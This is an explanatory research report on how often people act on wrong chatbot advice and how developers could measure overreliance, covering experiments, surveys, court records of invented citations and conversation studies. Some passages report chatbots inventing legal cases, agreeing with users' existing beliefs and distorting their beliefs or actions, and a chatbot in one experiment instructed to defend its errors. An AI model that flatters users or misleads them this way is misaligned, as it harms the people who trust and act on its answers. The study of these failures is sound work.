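Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* suggests that people might stop checking facts altogether if AI becomes accurate enough, but this is conjecture. Researchers could test it directly by giving people chatbots with error rates of, say, 10% and 1% for several months and comparing how many errors they caught, but the available evidence comes from much cruder comparisons.

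The best evidence that a chatbot's track record affects whether people catch its errors comes from the first experiment by Jones and colleagues. After four right answers, the chatbot persuaded 23 of 24 people to accept a false claim. When only half of its earlier answers were right, it persuaded 15 of 21. The groups are small, and a fall in errors from 50% to zero over four questions is very different from a fall from 10% to 1% over a year. The fourth experiment had a similar result. 90% of people switched their answer after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one, although only about half of those final claims were false.

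In the first experiment, people found out each time whether the chatbot had been right. In the second they did not, and its record made no difference. People who rarely learn of a chatbot's errors already treat it much as they would a perfect one, so better accuracy can do little to make them less careful. The worry applies more to work such as programming, where people discover many of the mistakes and could become less careful as mistakes become rarer.

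As models improve, people could also catch a smaller share of errors because the remaining ones are harder to spot. Yazan and colleagues planned to use questions that chatbots had answered badly in the past, but current models could answer most of them, so the researchers wrote new ones with traps in the wording or the sources. Denecke and Gabarron's participants were much better at spotting a crude error about heartburn than a plausible one about headaches. If developers remove the obvious errors first, users will follow a larger share of wrong answers even if they stay just as alert. This seems likely, but nobody has measured how large the effect is.

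Even so, a higher follow rate need not mean more harm. Suppose a chatbot's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, and the follow rate for wrong answers rises from 71% to 96%, as in the small comparison above. People would follow about 10 wrong answers in every 1,000 answers, down from 71. A follow rate of 71% can rise by a factor of at most about 1.4, so if the error rate falls by a larger factor, people will follow fewer wrong answers overall.

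Total harm could still grow if people used the chatbot for many more decisions or dropped other safeguards. Axios mentions a March 2026 study of service workers in which the main reason for not checking AI-generated content was that nobody paid attention to the errors. An employer that stops looking for mistakes because they have become rare may lose the last check before a wrong answer reaches a customer.

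### Using a follow rate from another product

The third experiment by Jones and colleagues shows that a follow rate measured in one setting can be a poor guide to another. All the participants were students at one university, and all received wrong advice on a question they had answered correctly and confidently. But the share who switched ranged from 6%, after a one-line message from an advisor they knew to be unreliable, to 67%, after a conversation with an advisor that had always been right.

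A developer who uses a follow rate measured on another system therefore needs to check how similar the two situations are. It matters whether users find out when the system is wrong, how sure they are of their own answers, whether they get only a verdict or a conversation, and whether they can see the error on the screen or would have to open a source to find it. For example, rates from older systems that only displayed a verdict may be too low for a chatbot that defends its answers.

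Even if the rate carries over, the effect of a wrong answer still depends on how many users already know the right one. Suppose a company applies the 48% from the third experiment to its medicines chatbot, which wrongly says "once a day". If 90% of its users know the right dosing frequency, the chatbot leads about 43 in every 100 users away from the right answer (0.9 × 48). If only 30% know it, the figure is about 14.

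The 48% could be too high or too low. Users who are less sure than those students would switch more often, but a chatbot that isn't told to persuade them would probably change fewer minds. The company could reasonably assume that a warmer style will make users more likely to accept the answer and that a link to the leaflet will help some of them catch the error. It would need data from its own product to know how many users follow a wrong dose.

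## How often do people act on AI advice in daily life?

Most people who discuss a personal problem with a chatbot say weeks later that they followed its advice. Nobody yet knows how often people act on wrong advice in daily life, because the available trials, surveys and case counts each lack a figure needed to work it out.

### A trial with a follow-up

The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which involved 2,302 adults, a broadly representative sample of the UK population. In July 2025, each participant chose health, careers or relationships as a topic, answered questions about it, and then talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

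The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups. In eight, the chatbot discussed the person's problem and gave advice. These groups differed in whether the chatbot's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for specific steps, and whether they included the participant's personal details. The ninth was a control group, whose members talked about hobbies or interests. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants returned and reported whether they had followed the advice.

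| Group | Said they had followed the advice |
|---|---|
| All eight advice groups | 75.6% |
| Advice groups, chatbot had personal details | 77.7% |
| Advice groups, chatbot had no personal details | 73.6% |
| People in the advice groups with the most severe problems | 62% |
| Control group (hobbies) | 59.5% |

Personal details made a small difference, but the researchers detected none from the other two changes to the instructions. Chatbots that retain months of conversations have far more information about their users than this one had, so personalisation could matter more in daily life. A separate breakdown by topic gives lower rates throughout, with people following health advice (73.0%) more often than career advice (64.8%).

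Luettgau and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the stakes of the main piece of advice in each conversation, based on how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take. More than 60% of people said they had followed advice with high or very high stakes. The researchers conclude that users don't adjust their reliance to the possible consequences.

That conclusion is stronger than the data support. The estimate suggested that people followed advice less often when the stakes were higher, and its margin of error only just included no change. Most participants raised fairly low-stakes issues, and very few received advice in the highest-stakes category. Two or three weeks is also a short time to change careers or end a marriage, so some people who "followed" high-stakes advice may have taken only a first step, such as looking at job adverts.

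### Mostly sound advice

The 75.6% is a follow rate for advice that had been screened for harm, so it measures something different from the similar follow rates for wrong answers in laboratory experiments. A second AI model, trained on ratings by clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors, checked every reply before the participant saw it. If it flagged a reply as harmful, the system discarded the reply and generated another. The researchers later reviewed the flagged replies and judged 0.09% of all the chatbot's messages to be potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one of these messages.

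The trial therefore measured how often people follow mostly sound advice. Some wrong advice probably got through, because a filter for harm doesn't check whether a statement is true, and the researchers didn't test the accuracy of technical advice. They can't say who received wrong advice or what those people did.

If the 22 people had seen the harmful replies and followed them as often as others followed sound advice, about 17 would have acted on them (22 × 0.756), or 0.7% of participants. The true number could be lower, because harmful advice might put people off. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with a poor justification. A person can also follow one suggestion from a long conversation and ignore the harmful one. Even a trial without the filter could not have measured the rate precisely,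 since a follow rate based on 22 people has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way.

The filter also limits what the trial can show about harm. At the follow-up, average well-being was about the same in the advice groups as in the control group, and depression or anxiety symptoms had become clearly worse in about 6–8% of people in every group. These results are reassuring about ordinary advice from a filtered chatbot, but they don't show that following bad advice is harmless.

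### What the control group implies

The control group's 59.5% is surprisingly high for people who had only chatted about their hobbies. This is partly because the chatbot gave them advice too, about 0.4 suggestions per exchange. Someone who talked about board games and then tried one the chatbot recommended could truthfully say yes. But some people may have said yes because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it or misremembered what they had done.

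A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *t* be the share of people who really followed the advice, and *s* the share of the remaining people who wrongly said that they had:

*Reported share = t + (1 − t) × s*

If nobody in the control group followed any advice, all of the 59.5% is false reporting. In that case, if people in the advice groups were equally likely to report falsely, the share of them who really followed the advice was (75.6 − 59.5) ÷ (100 − 59.5), or about 40%. If everybody in both groups answered accurately, the share was 75.6%. The true share is probably between these two figures, and well above 40%, because at least some people in the control group must have followed a suggestion.

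The 16-point difference between the groups compares how often people followed advice about problems with how often they followed advice about hobbies, so it is not the share of people whom advice influenced.

Both figures, like any follow rate, include people who would have done the same thing without the advice. To account for them, the researchers would have had to record what people in both groups did about the same kind of problem. People were more likely to follow advice they found surprising, which is some evidence that the advice did more than confirm existing plans. However, the researchers did not vary how surprising the advice was, so this is only a correlation.

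### Surveys on health advice

Surveys cover the chatbots people normally use, with no added filter, but they mostly ask why people use them. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026. Two other representative US surveys come closer to asking what people did after getting an answer. *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI*, a press release from the health charity West Health (2026), reports a Gallup survey of 5,660 adults from late 2025. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March 2026.

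In the table, words in quotation marks are from the questionnaire. The other questions are paraphrases, because West Health and KFF did not print the exact wording with their results.

| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Chatbot users | Do you ever use chatbots "To help decide whether to go to a doctor or other healthcare provider"? | 29% yes |
| Pew Research Center | People who use chatbots for health | "how helpful is the health and medical information you get" from chatbots? | 47% extremely or very helpful, 5% not too or not at all |
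| West Health | People who used AI for health in the past 30 days | Did AI advice lead you not to see a provider you would otherwise have seen? | 14% yes |
| West Health | People who used AI for health in the past 30 days | Did AI recommend anything you believed was unsafe? | 11% yes |
| KFF | People who used AI for physical health in the past year | Did you later follow up with a doctor or other provider? | 58% yes |
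| KFF | People who used AI for mental health in the past year | Did you later follow up with a mental health professional? | 42% yes |

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that the 29% in Pew's survey amounts to 15% of all US adults. These people use chatbots to help make a decision that can matter a great deal. But we can't tell from the survey question what the chatbot recommended, whether it was right, or what the person decided. The high helpfulness ratings don't show whether the advice was right either, because someone who acts on a wrong answer and never finds out may well call it helpful.

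West Health's 14% is the most useful of these figures because it concerns something people did and compares it with what they would have done without AI. It still doesn't measure harm, because it counts someone who skipped an appointment for a cold, and saved time and money, the same as someone who skipped one for chest pain and may have been in danger. It also relies on people's guesses about what they would otherwise have done.

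West Health's projection that 14 million Americans skipped a visit seems inconsistent with its estimate that about 66 million adults have used AI for health, since 14% of 66 million is only about 9 million.

The 11% who received advice they thought unsafe are mostly the wrong group for estimating overreliance, because they noticed a problem or thought they did. A patient who follows dangerous advice believing it is safe would not report having received unsafe advice.

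KFF's results are easy to misread. In its survey, 58% of people followed up with a doctor about their physical health, so roughly 42% did not. That is three times the share in West Health's survey who skipped a visit because of AI, but the surveys cover different periods and their questions differ. Many people who don't see a doctor after asking a chatbot never intended to, and some had no need to. People who did follow up may also have acted on the chatbot's advice first. A patient who halves his dose on that advice and sees his doctor a month later counts as having followed up.

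In a later poll, from May 2026, 56% of adults felt confident that they could tell true from false health information from a chatbot, as did 69% of people who used AI for health at least monthly (KFF, 2026). Experiments give little reason to assume that they can. The same poll found that only 36% of people regularly check health information from social media with a doctor, but that question was not about AI.

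### Surveys on money advice

There seems to be no comparable representative survey on how often people act on AI advice about money. The figure being cited comes from a 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults by Pearl.com, a professional services platform. According to PBS News' *When managing your money* (2026), 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice.

This is weak evidence, partly because a company that sells professional services stands to gain if people distrust chatbots. The 19% figure also looks too high. Pew found that about half of US adults used chatbots in 2026, so if the figure refers to all adults, nearly two in five chatbot users would have lost money this way. If it refers only to people who had taken financial advice from a chatbot, we can infer much less from it about the population.

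A loss doesn't prove that the advice was wrong. Someone could follow a chatbot's sensible advice to buy an index fund just before the market fell, and truthfully report losing $100. To judge the advice, a survey would also have to measure gains and compare the results with those of similar people who decided without AI.

### Invented citations in court

Court records don't depend on people's memories or on what they are willing to admit. When somebody files a document that cites a case invented by a chatbot, the judge can look it up and find that it doesn't exist. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up.

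Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public list of court decisions about AI hallucinations. It had 87 entries in May 2025, according to the law blog post *"AI Hallucination Cases," from Courts All Over the World* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025), and about 712 by the end of that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The latest exact count, from the company blog Vaquill, was 2,184 on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. Hicks notes that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves.

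These cases establish that people, including trained lawyers, sometimes rely on invented citations even when the penalty can be severe. The total is also a reasonable minimum for how often courts have dealt with the problem. The number of documents with invented citations must be higher, for several reasons:

- A judge or an opponent has to notice the citation.
- The court has to mention it in a decision. An analysis by Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, left out a lawyer whom judges had questioned about invented citations, because the court had not yet issued a written opinion.
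- Someone has to find the decision. The Volokh Conspiracy points out that many decisions by US state trial courts never reach a searchable database. Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, asks readers to send in cases that are missing.

### Why the count gives no rate

The list grew 25-fold in less than 17 months, but this doesn't mean that people became 25 times as careless. The number of recorded cases depends on several things at once:

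*Recorded cases = documents drafted with AI × share with an invented citation that the filer missed × share that end up on the list*

Only the number of recorded cases is known, and that number can rise even when the share of documents with an invented citation falls. Suppose that in one year people file 20,000 documents drafted with AI, 1% contain an invented citation, and half of those end up on the list, which makes 100 cases. The next year, people file 800,000 such documents, 0.5% contain an invented citation, and half of those again end up on the list. That makes 2,000 cases, 20 times as many as the year before, even though the rate has halved.

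Something like this could be happening, since AI use in legal work is growing quickly. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Judges have probably also become more alert to invented citations, which would raise the count even if nothing else changed.

For the same reason, the list can't show who is most likely to rely too heavily on AI. People representing themselves may check less carefully than lawyers, or they may file more documents drafted with AI. The large share of American cases could reflect heavier AI use, more lawsuits or better access to court records.

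A follow rate is even harder to get from the list, because everyone on it relied on an invented citation. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for precedents, finds that two of them don't exist and deletes them leaves no trace in the court record. The list would be the same whether there were one such lawyer for every lawyer on it, which would make the follow rate 50%, or 99, which would make it 1%.

A researcher could not calculate a follow rate from the AI's error rate alone. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who found that specialised legal research tools gave hallucinated answers 17% to 33% of the time. The researcher would also need to know how many of those answers lawyers caught before filing.

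The list is also a poor guide to severity, because it contains only mistakes that somebody caught, usually before they could decide a case. The worst outcome would be a judge ruling against someone based on a precedent that doesn't exist, and such a ruling would be missing from the list if nobody noticed the error.

### Overreliance among reported AI incidents

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, from chatbots to self-driving cars. To find out how many incidents involved overreliance, Ibrahim and colleagues gave the titles and descriptions of 1,339 of them to three language models. They counted an incident only if all three models classified it as a case of people relying on an AI system without adequate checking or supervision. They did not count scams, deepfakes, or AI errors that involved no human failure to check. Of the 1,339 incidents, 147,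 or 11%, met this test.

The true share could be quite different. One of the researchers labelled 100 of the incidents without seeing the models' answers, and agreed with the models on 78. The published scores imply that the researcher saw overreliance in about 26 of the 37 incidents the models labelled as overreliance, and in about 11 of the other 63. If those proportions held across the whole database, about 310 incidents, or 23%, would involve overreliance by the researcher's standard. This estimate is rough because it depends on one person's judgement and the paper is inconsistent about how many of the 100 incidents the models labelled as overreliance. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend using the labels only to describe trends.

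The figure, whether 11% or 23%, is a share of reported incidents, not the share of wrong answers that people accept or the share of users who overrely. It can change while people's reliance stays the same. If journalists reported another 500 deepfake scams, it would fall from 11% to 8% (147 ÷ 1,839).

Incident reports also over-represent harm that is dramatic and easy to trace. If the man who takes his apixaban once a day has a stroke, his doctors may attribute it to his heart condition and never ask where he got his dosing instructions. An invented court case is much easier to link to a chatbot, so comparing the two kinds of report would make legal errors look more common than medical ones.

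The hospital researchers who counted medication errors avoided this problem by starting from all the drug orders rather than from the injuries. A similar study of courts could take a random sample of filings and check every citation against court records. The Free Law Project, the organisation behind Hicks's article, builds free tools for this. The study would give the share of filings with an invented citation, but it would miss the drafts that lawyers corrected before filing. An AI developer is better placed to count those because it has the conversations in which the wrong answers appeared. Anthropic has already studied reliance in conversations with its chatbot Claude.

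## How can a developer measure reliance in a product already in use?

A developer can record whether users copy an answer, open its sources or later mention acting on it, but these records seldom show what people did after closing the chat. To estimate the effect of a wrong answer, the developer needs to know three things that no single method can supply: whether the answer was wrong, whether the user acted on it, and what the user would have done without it.

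| Method | What the developer observes | What the developer misses |
|---|---|---|
| Records of accepted, copied or edited output | How much of an answer the user took | Whether the answer was right, and what the user did with the text elsewhere |
| Source clicks and follow-up questions | Checking inside the product | Checking anywhere else |
| Signs in later messages | Users who say that they acted | Users who act and never mention it |
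| Follow-up surveys | What people say they did | People who don't reply or misremember |
| Planted errors in a consenting panel | Whether people catch a known error | How people behave outside a study |
| Tracing users who received a wrong answer | What followed a real error | Errors that nobody discovers |
| Random comparison of interface versions | Whether a design change alters reliance | How users would have decided with no AI at all |

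### Copying and editing

Ibrahim and colleagues propose that researchers studying reliance on chatbots measure how much of an answer people use, instead of only whether they accept or reject it. They also propose following up on how things turned out and recording other behaviour, such as clicks on sources.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the chatbot's text into the user's final version, divided by the length of the text. It is easy to calculate but can be misleading. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for a 300-character note on her father's medicines, and the note wrongly says that he takes apixaban "once a day". If she corrects "once" to "twice", she changes three characters, or 1% of the note. Another woman rewrites half of her note in friendlier words but keeps "once a day". Her edit distance is much larger, so she seems to have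 relied on the chatbot less, yet only she passed on the error. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest recording which components of an answer people accept. That would distinguish the two women if the developer knows which component is wrong.

Reliance is easier to measure in programming tools because the user often acts inside the product. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices, divided usage logs into sequences of a question, a reply and a change to the code. It labelled a sequence as overreliance if the user asked a question based on a misconception, the chatbot confirmed the misconception, and the user then applied conceptually wrong code. If the user ignored the bad reply, the study labelled the sequence as appropriate self-reliance. An overreliance label doesn't establish that the chatbot caused the mistake, since the user already had the misconception.

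Mouse and keyboard records can add detail about how people use an answer. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses of 77 participants. With a chatbot's help, the participants ranked survival equipment, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot's answers contained planted errors, including 11 in the article summary and 20 in the travel advice. For those two tasks, the measure of overreliance was the share of planted errors that remained in a participant's final work. For the ranking task, the researchers compared each person's performance with and without the chatbot.

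Software then grouped similar stretches of activity, each 10 to 60 seconds long, and the researchers looked for groups with unusually high or low scores. They found five patterns:

- In the travel task, people with high overreliance copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. People with low overreliance did so one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterwards.
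- In the article and travel tasks, some people with low overreliance began by reading the task carefully.
- In the ranking task, people with high overreliance returned to the chatbot for each item, while those with low overreliance read its answer and then ranked the items alone.
- In the article task, people with high overreliance moved large blocks of text, while those with low overreliance changed particular words.
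- In the ranking task, nine people with high overreliance paused and questioned the chatbot, but then accepted its answer.

The last pattern shows that users do not always catch an error by asking a follow-up question. But the researchers had told the chatbot to defend its errors, so a chatbot that admits mistakes might have produced fewer such cases.

These patterns are not yet reliable enough to flag overreliance automatically. Liu and colleagues say that they have too little data to build a predictive model, and that time pressure, low motivation or lack of expertise could produce the same behaviour. The link between copying and overreliance is also partly inevitable when the chatbot's text is faulty, because someone who pastes whole paragraphs of it will usually keep its errors. In a product that is mostly right, most people who copy heavily would be copying correct answers. Liu and colleagues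 also used a browser extension that recorded both the chatbot page and the page where people did the task, whereas a chatbot company normally sees only its own page.

### Source clicks, questions and objections

A product that links to its sources can count how often users open them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that using answers heavily while rarely checking them may be a sign of overreliance. Clicks are only a partial measure of checking, because they don't show whether the user read or understood the page. They also miss checks made outside the product, such as a patient reading the leaflet in the medicine box. Zheng and colleagues recorded source openings and reading time in their experiment, but they made everyone wait at least 20 seconds before moving on. In a live product, a long reading time could just mean that someone left the window open.

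Users' questions in the chat are another sign of checking. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) used a language model to look for 11 behaviours in each of 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. It found that users checked facts in 8.7% of conversations, questioned Claude's reasoning in 15.8% and pointed out missing context in 20.3%.

Users checked facts in 5.5% of conversations where Claude produced something such as a document or a piece of code, compared with 9.2% of other conversations. Polished work may look as if it needs no checking, but Anthropic points out that users may test code or show a draft to a colleague outside the chat.

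The other 91.3% of conversations can't be counted as overreliance, because many answers were presumably right, some needed no checking, and some users will have checked them elsewhere or against what they already knew. The sample also left out people who left after one answer, who may check less than people who continue the conversation.

A user's objection is a weak sign that an answer was wrong. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined replies from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. In each selected reply, the chatbot clearly agreed or disagreed with a position the user had stated. A language model then judged whether the chatbot was right and whether the user objected in the next message.

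| Chatbot's reply | Users who objected when it was right | Users who objected when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the user | 7.2% | 12.2% |
| Disagreed with the user | 19.3% | 23.8% |

Users' objections depended more on whether the chatbot agreed with them than on whether it was right. If 10% of a chatbot's replies were wrong and users objected at the rates in the first row, then out of 1,000 replies, the 100 wrong ones would draw about 12 objections and the 900 right ones about 65. A developer who treated objections as error reports would miss 88 of the 100 errors, and five out of six reports would be false alarms. These rates are rough because the model that counted objections found only about 45% of the disagreements in another dataset, and Huang included only users who replied.

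A developer who tried to avoid these problems by having language models play the part of users would conclude that real users catch far more errors than they do. The main simulated user in Huang's study objected to 58.1% of wrong agreements and 16.2% of right ones.

Other kinds of follow-up are even harder to interpret. *MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a pilot study in which 61.5% of all conversations, and 80% of those about coding, included at least one follow-up prompt. Some of those prompts may have been attempts to fix a bad answer, while others were just the next step in the work.

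### Signs in later messages that the user acted

People sometimes return to a conversation and describe what they did. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched for such messages in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They studied whether Claude had distorted people's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They considered an action distorted if it conflicted with the person's own values, for example if someone sent their partner a message written by Claude that didn't express what the sender felt.

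The analysis had three main steps:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. This left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35%.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the potential for each type of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe.
3. When the potential was moderate or severe, Opus looked for signs that the distortion had taken hold, such as regret or an action based on a false belief.

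| Type of distortion | Severe potential | Signs that it had taken hold |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

The 0.048% amounts to about 720 conversations and the 0.018% to about 270. Some users came to believe in conspiracies against them, then ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. Others sent messages Claude had drafted and regretted it, with remarks such as "I should have listened to my own intuition".

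The third step covered moderate as well as severe cases, so dividing 0.048 by 0.076 does not give the share of severe distortions that took hold. Sharma and colleagues summarise the moderate and severe cases from about 7,200 conversations for beliefs and 13,200 for actions. If those were all the cases, Opus detected signs that the distortion had taken hold in about 10% of the belief cases and 2% of the action cases. Neither percentage is a follow rate, because most users probably gave no indication of what they did.

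The study measures distorted judgement rather than factual error, so its 0.048% is not the share of wrong answers that people act on. Opus did not check each answer against a reliable source, so it could easily have missed a wrong dosing frequency in an otherwise sensible reply. Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by agreeing with what they already thought, and it rarely made things up. A user who regretted sending a message could count as a case even if the message contained nothing false.

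### How reliable are these rates?

To test the grading, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales: the three types of distortion and four risk factors, such as emotional attachment to the chatbot. Opus matched 74% of these 350 grades exactly and came within one level on 96%. The second figure is lenient because it counts Opus as right even when it called a moderate case severe. The conversations were all in English and came from people who had rated Claude's replies, and the researchers deliberately included many severe cases. Opus might be more or less accurate on ordinary conversations.

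The researchers tested the screening model on 5,000 other conversations. It dropped 11.7% of those in which Opus found a moderate or severe potential for distortion.

They had much less evidence on the third step. They revised the instructions until the model's labels matched their own on a handful of examples, and they found no examples for value judgements. They argue that a model prone to false alarms would have flagged many more conversations. This limits how often the model can have been wrong, but a small number of false alarms could still make up a large share of such rare findings. If the third step wrongly flagged 5% of the roughly 7,200 conversations about beliefs, nearly half of the 720 would be false alarms.

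Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher than their estimates. Someone who acts on Claude's advice may never report it, or may mention it only in a new conversation, and the study examined each conversation separately. People may also not realise that they were misled. In most of the cases involving beliefs, users still held the false belief when the conversation ended. The screening model also misses some cases, which lowers the estimates. These reasons are convincing, but the true rates could still be lower than the estimates, because false alarms raise them.

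A developer would not have found most of these cases through user ratings. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Only conversations with signs of distorted actions or value judgements scored below average, probably because those signs often included regret. A developer who looks for harm in low-rated conversations will therefore mostly find users who have already noticed the problem.

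### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

A developer who uses a model to search for signs of reliance can correct the result for the model's mistakes. The correction requires two figures. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the model flags, and specificity is the share of other conversations that it correctly leaves unflagged. The model flags some real cases and some false alarms:

*Flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)*

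Solving for the true rate gives:

*True rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

Suppose a model with a sensitivity of 0.80 flags 1.2% of conversations as showing that a user acted on a wrong answer. If its specificity is 0.995, the true rate is (0.012 + 0.995 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.0088, or 0.88%. With a specificity of 0.99, the true rate is 0.25%.

| Specificity | True rate | Real cases flagged per 10,000 conversations | False alarms per 10,000 conversations | Share of flags that are real |
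|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 0.88% | 70 | 50 | 58% |
| 0.99 | 0.25% | 20 | 100 | 17% |

A difference of half a percentage point in specificity changes the estimated true rate by a factor of about 3.5. The estimate is zero at a specificity of 0.988 and negative below that. A negative estimate means that at least one of the figures is wrong.

The problem arises because the behaviour is rare. If the model that produced Anthropic's 8.7% figure for checking facts also had a sensitivity of 0.80, the same change in specificity would move the corrected figure only from 10.3% to 9.7%.

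A small validation set can't settle whether specificity is 0.995 or 0.99. Among 1,000 conversations that reviewers know are not real cases, the model would wrongly flag about five at the higher specificity and ten at the lower one, and chance alone could produce that difference. Reviewing flagged conversations is much more efficient. In a sample of 100, about 58 would be real at the higher specificity and 17 at the lower one. The developer can then use a simpler formula:

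*True rate = flagged rate × share of flags that are real ÷ sensitivity*

Sensitivity is harder to measure, because reviewers have to find the cases the model missed. In the first row of the table, the model misses about 18 real cases among 9,880 unflagged conversations, so a reviewer would have to read about 550 of them to find one. Reviewers can save time by reading mainly the conversations that a second, less strict model flags, but they would still miss cases that neither model catches.

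Both formulas are accurate only if the model makes mistakes at the same rate in the validation sample as in the product. A developer should therefore repeat the validation when the chatbot, the classifier or the mix of users changes.

No formula can recover information that users never wrote. If the man who skips his evening apixaban doesn't mention it, even a perfect classifier would find no sign of it in his conversation.

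### Follow-up surveys and donated histories

Follow-up surveys, like the one in the UK AI Security Institute's trial, can reach people who leave without saying what they did. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest timing the follow-up to suit the task, immediately after a factual question and days or weeks after advice or plans.

The wording of the question also matters. To answer "Did you follow the advice?", people have to remember the advice, and the wording encourages them to say yes. A developer can instead ask about the behaviour directly, for example "How many apixaban tablets did you take yesterday?", and compare the answer with what the chatbot recommended.

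A survey can also reveal errors that don't show in the conversation. In the *MonitrLLM* pilot, one participant had a conversation with 16 follow-up exchanges and rated it 4 out of 5. The participant said only in a separate note on the outcome that the replies were wrong about 10% of the time. But a survey still misses errors that people haven't noticed.

Low response rates can make a survey almost useless. If 10% of users reply and 30% of them say they acted on an answer, the share of all users who would say so could be anywhere from 3% to 93%, depending on how the other 90% would have replied. A developer would learn more by contacting a few hundred randomly chosen users several times than by messaging everybody once.

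Some people will let researchers study their whole chat history. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, built a tool that lets people donate this data without giving up privacy, and analysed 140,000 prompts from 52 people. They looked for prompts in which people asked the chatbot to make a personal judgement or decision for them, such as whether to quit a job. Participants underestimated how often they did this, and many were surprised and unhappy when they saw the results.

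Donated chat histories cover many conversations, so researchers can connect advice given in one with a remark made weeks later in another. Cheng and colleagues used donated histories to classify what people asked, excluding factual questions, but did not classify what people did next. People who volunteer their chat histories may differ from other users.

### Planted errors and consent

A developer can measure how often people catch errors by planting some in answers shown to a panel of users who have agreed to take part. The developer then knows which answers are wrong and can see who accepts them. With several types of question, the developer can also draw what Ibrahim and colleagues call a calibration curve, which compares how often people rely on answers with how often those answers are right. Suppose that panel members follow 90% of a chatbot's answers about storing medicines, of which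 98% are right, and 88% of its answers about drug interactions, of which 70% are right. The panel members barely adjust their reliance to the difference in accuracy, and the developer should probably start with drug interactions.

Planting errors in live answers would be wrong, at least where anyone could be hurt. The man who asks about apixaban is about to take the drug, and accepting general terms of service doesn't mean he has meaningfully consented to risk a stroke for a company's research. Even an error that looks harmless, such as a wrong museum price, can cost somebody money, and users who discovered the practice would have good reason to distrust every answer.

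Liu and colleagues avoided these dangers by using invented tasks, obtaining informed consent and having an ethics board approve the study. A company could also tell panel members in advance that some answers will be wrong, and correct every error before the session ends.

Telling people about the errors could make them more careful than usual. Earlier experiments suggest the effect may be small. When Jones and colleagues told participants to think critically, the participants still followed most of the advice. Invented tasks are probably a bigger problem, because panel members have less reason to check advice about a medicine they will not take. A company can make the test more realistic by using mistakes its chatbot has made and keeping them rare over several months.

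### Tracing users who received a wrong answer

A developer can study errors the product has already made, which avoids the ethical problem of planting new ones, but someone has to find them first. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) includes a fact-check of 50 conversations. Only 12 had replies with factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented books attributed to real authors. Users did not always notice them, and in two cases the user chose the option with the most mistakes.

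Once a developer knows that an answer was wrong, it can look for everyone who received it. If the error is dangerous, the developer's first duty is to tell them. In the same message, the developer can ask whether they had already acted on the answer. The replies measure how often people relied on a real error in daily life.

The developer also needs a comparison group. Chatbots often give different answers to much the same question, as with the two descriptions of a brain haemorrhage in the study by Bean and colleagues. Suppose a chatbot wrongly told some patients to take apixaban once a day and correctly told others, who asked in much the same way, to take it twice. If 35% of the first group and 5% of the second took it once a day, the wrong answer raised that share by 30 percentage points compared with the right one.

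That difference is larger than the effect of a wrong answer as defined earlier, because the right answer will have corrected some people's mistakes. If, without a chatbot's answer, 15% of similar patients would take the drug once a day, the wrong answer raised the share by 20 points and the right answer lowered it by 10.

This method works only for errors discovered while the records still exist. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for a limited time, so to study changes over a year, Sharma and colleagues had to use conversations that users had rated. People may also be embarrassed to admit that they followed bad advice, or may have stopped using the product.

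### Comparing versions at random

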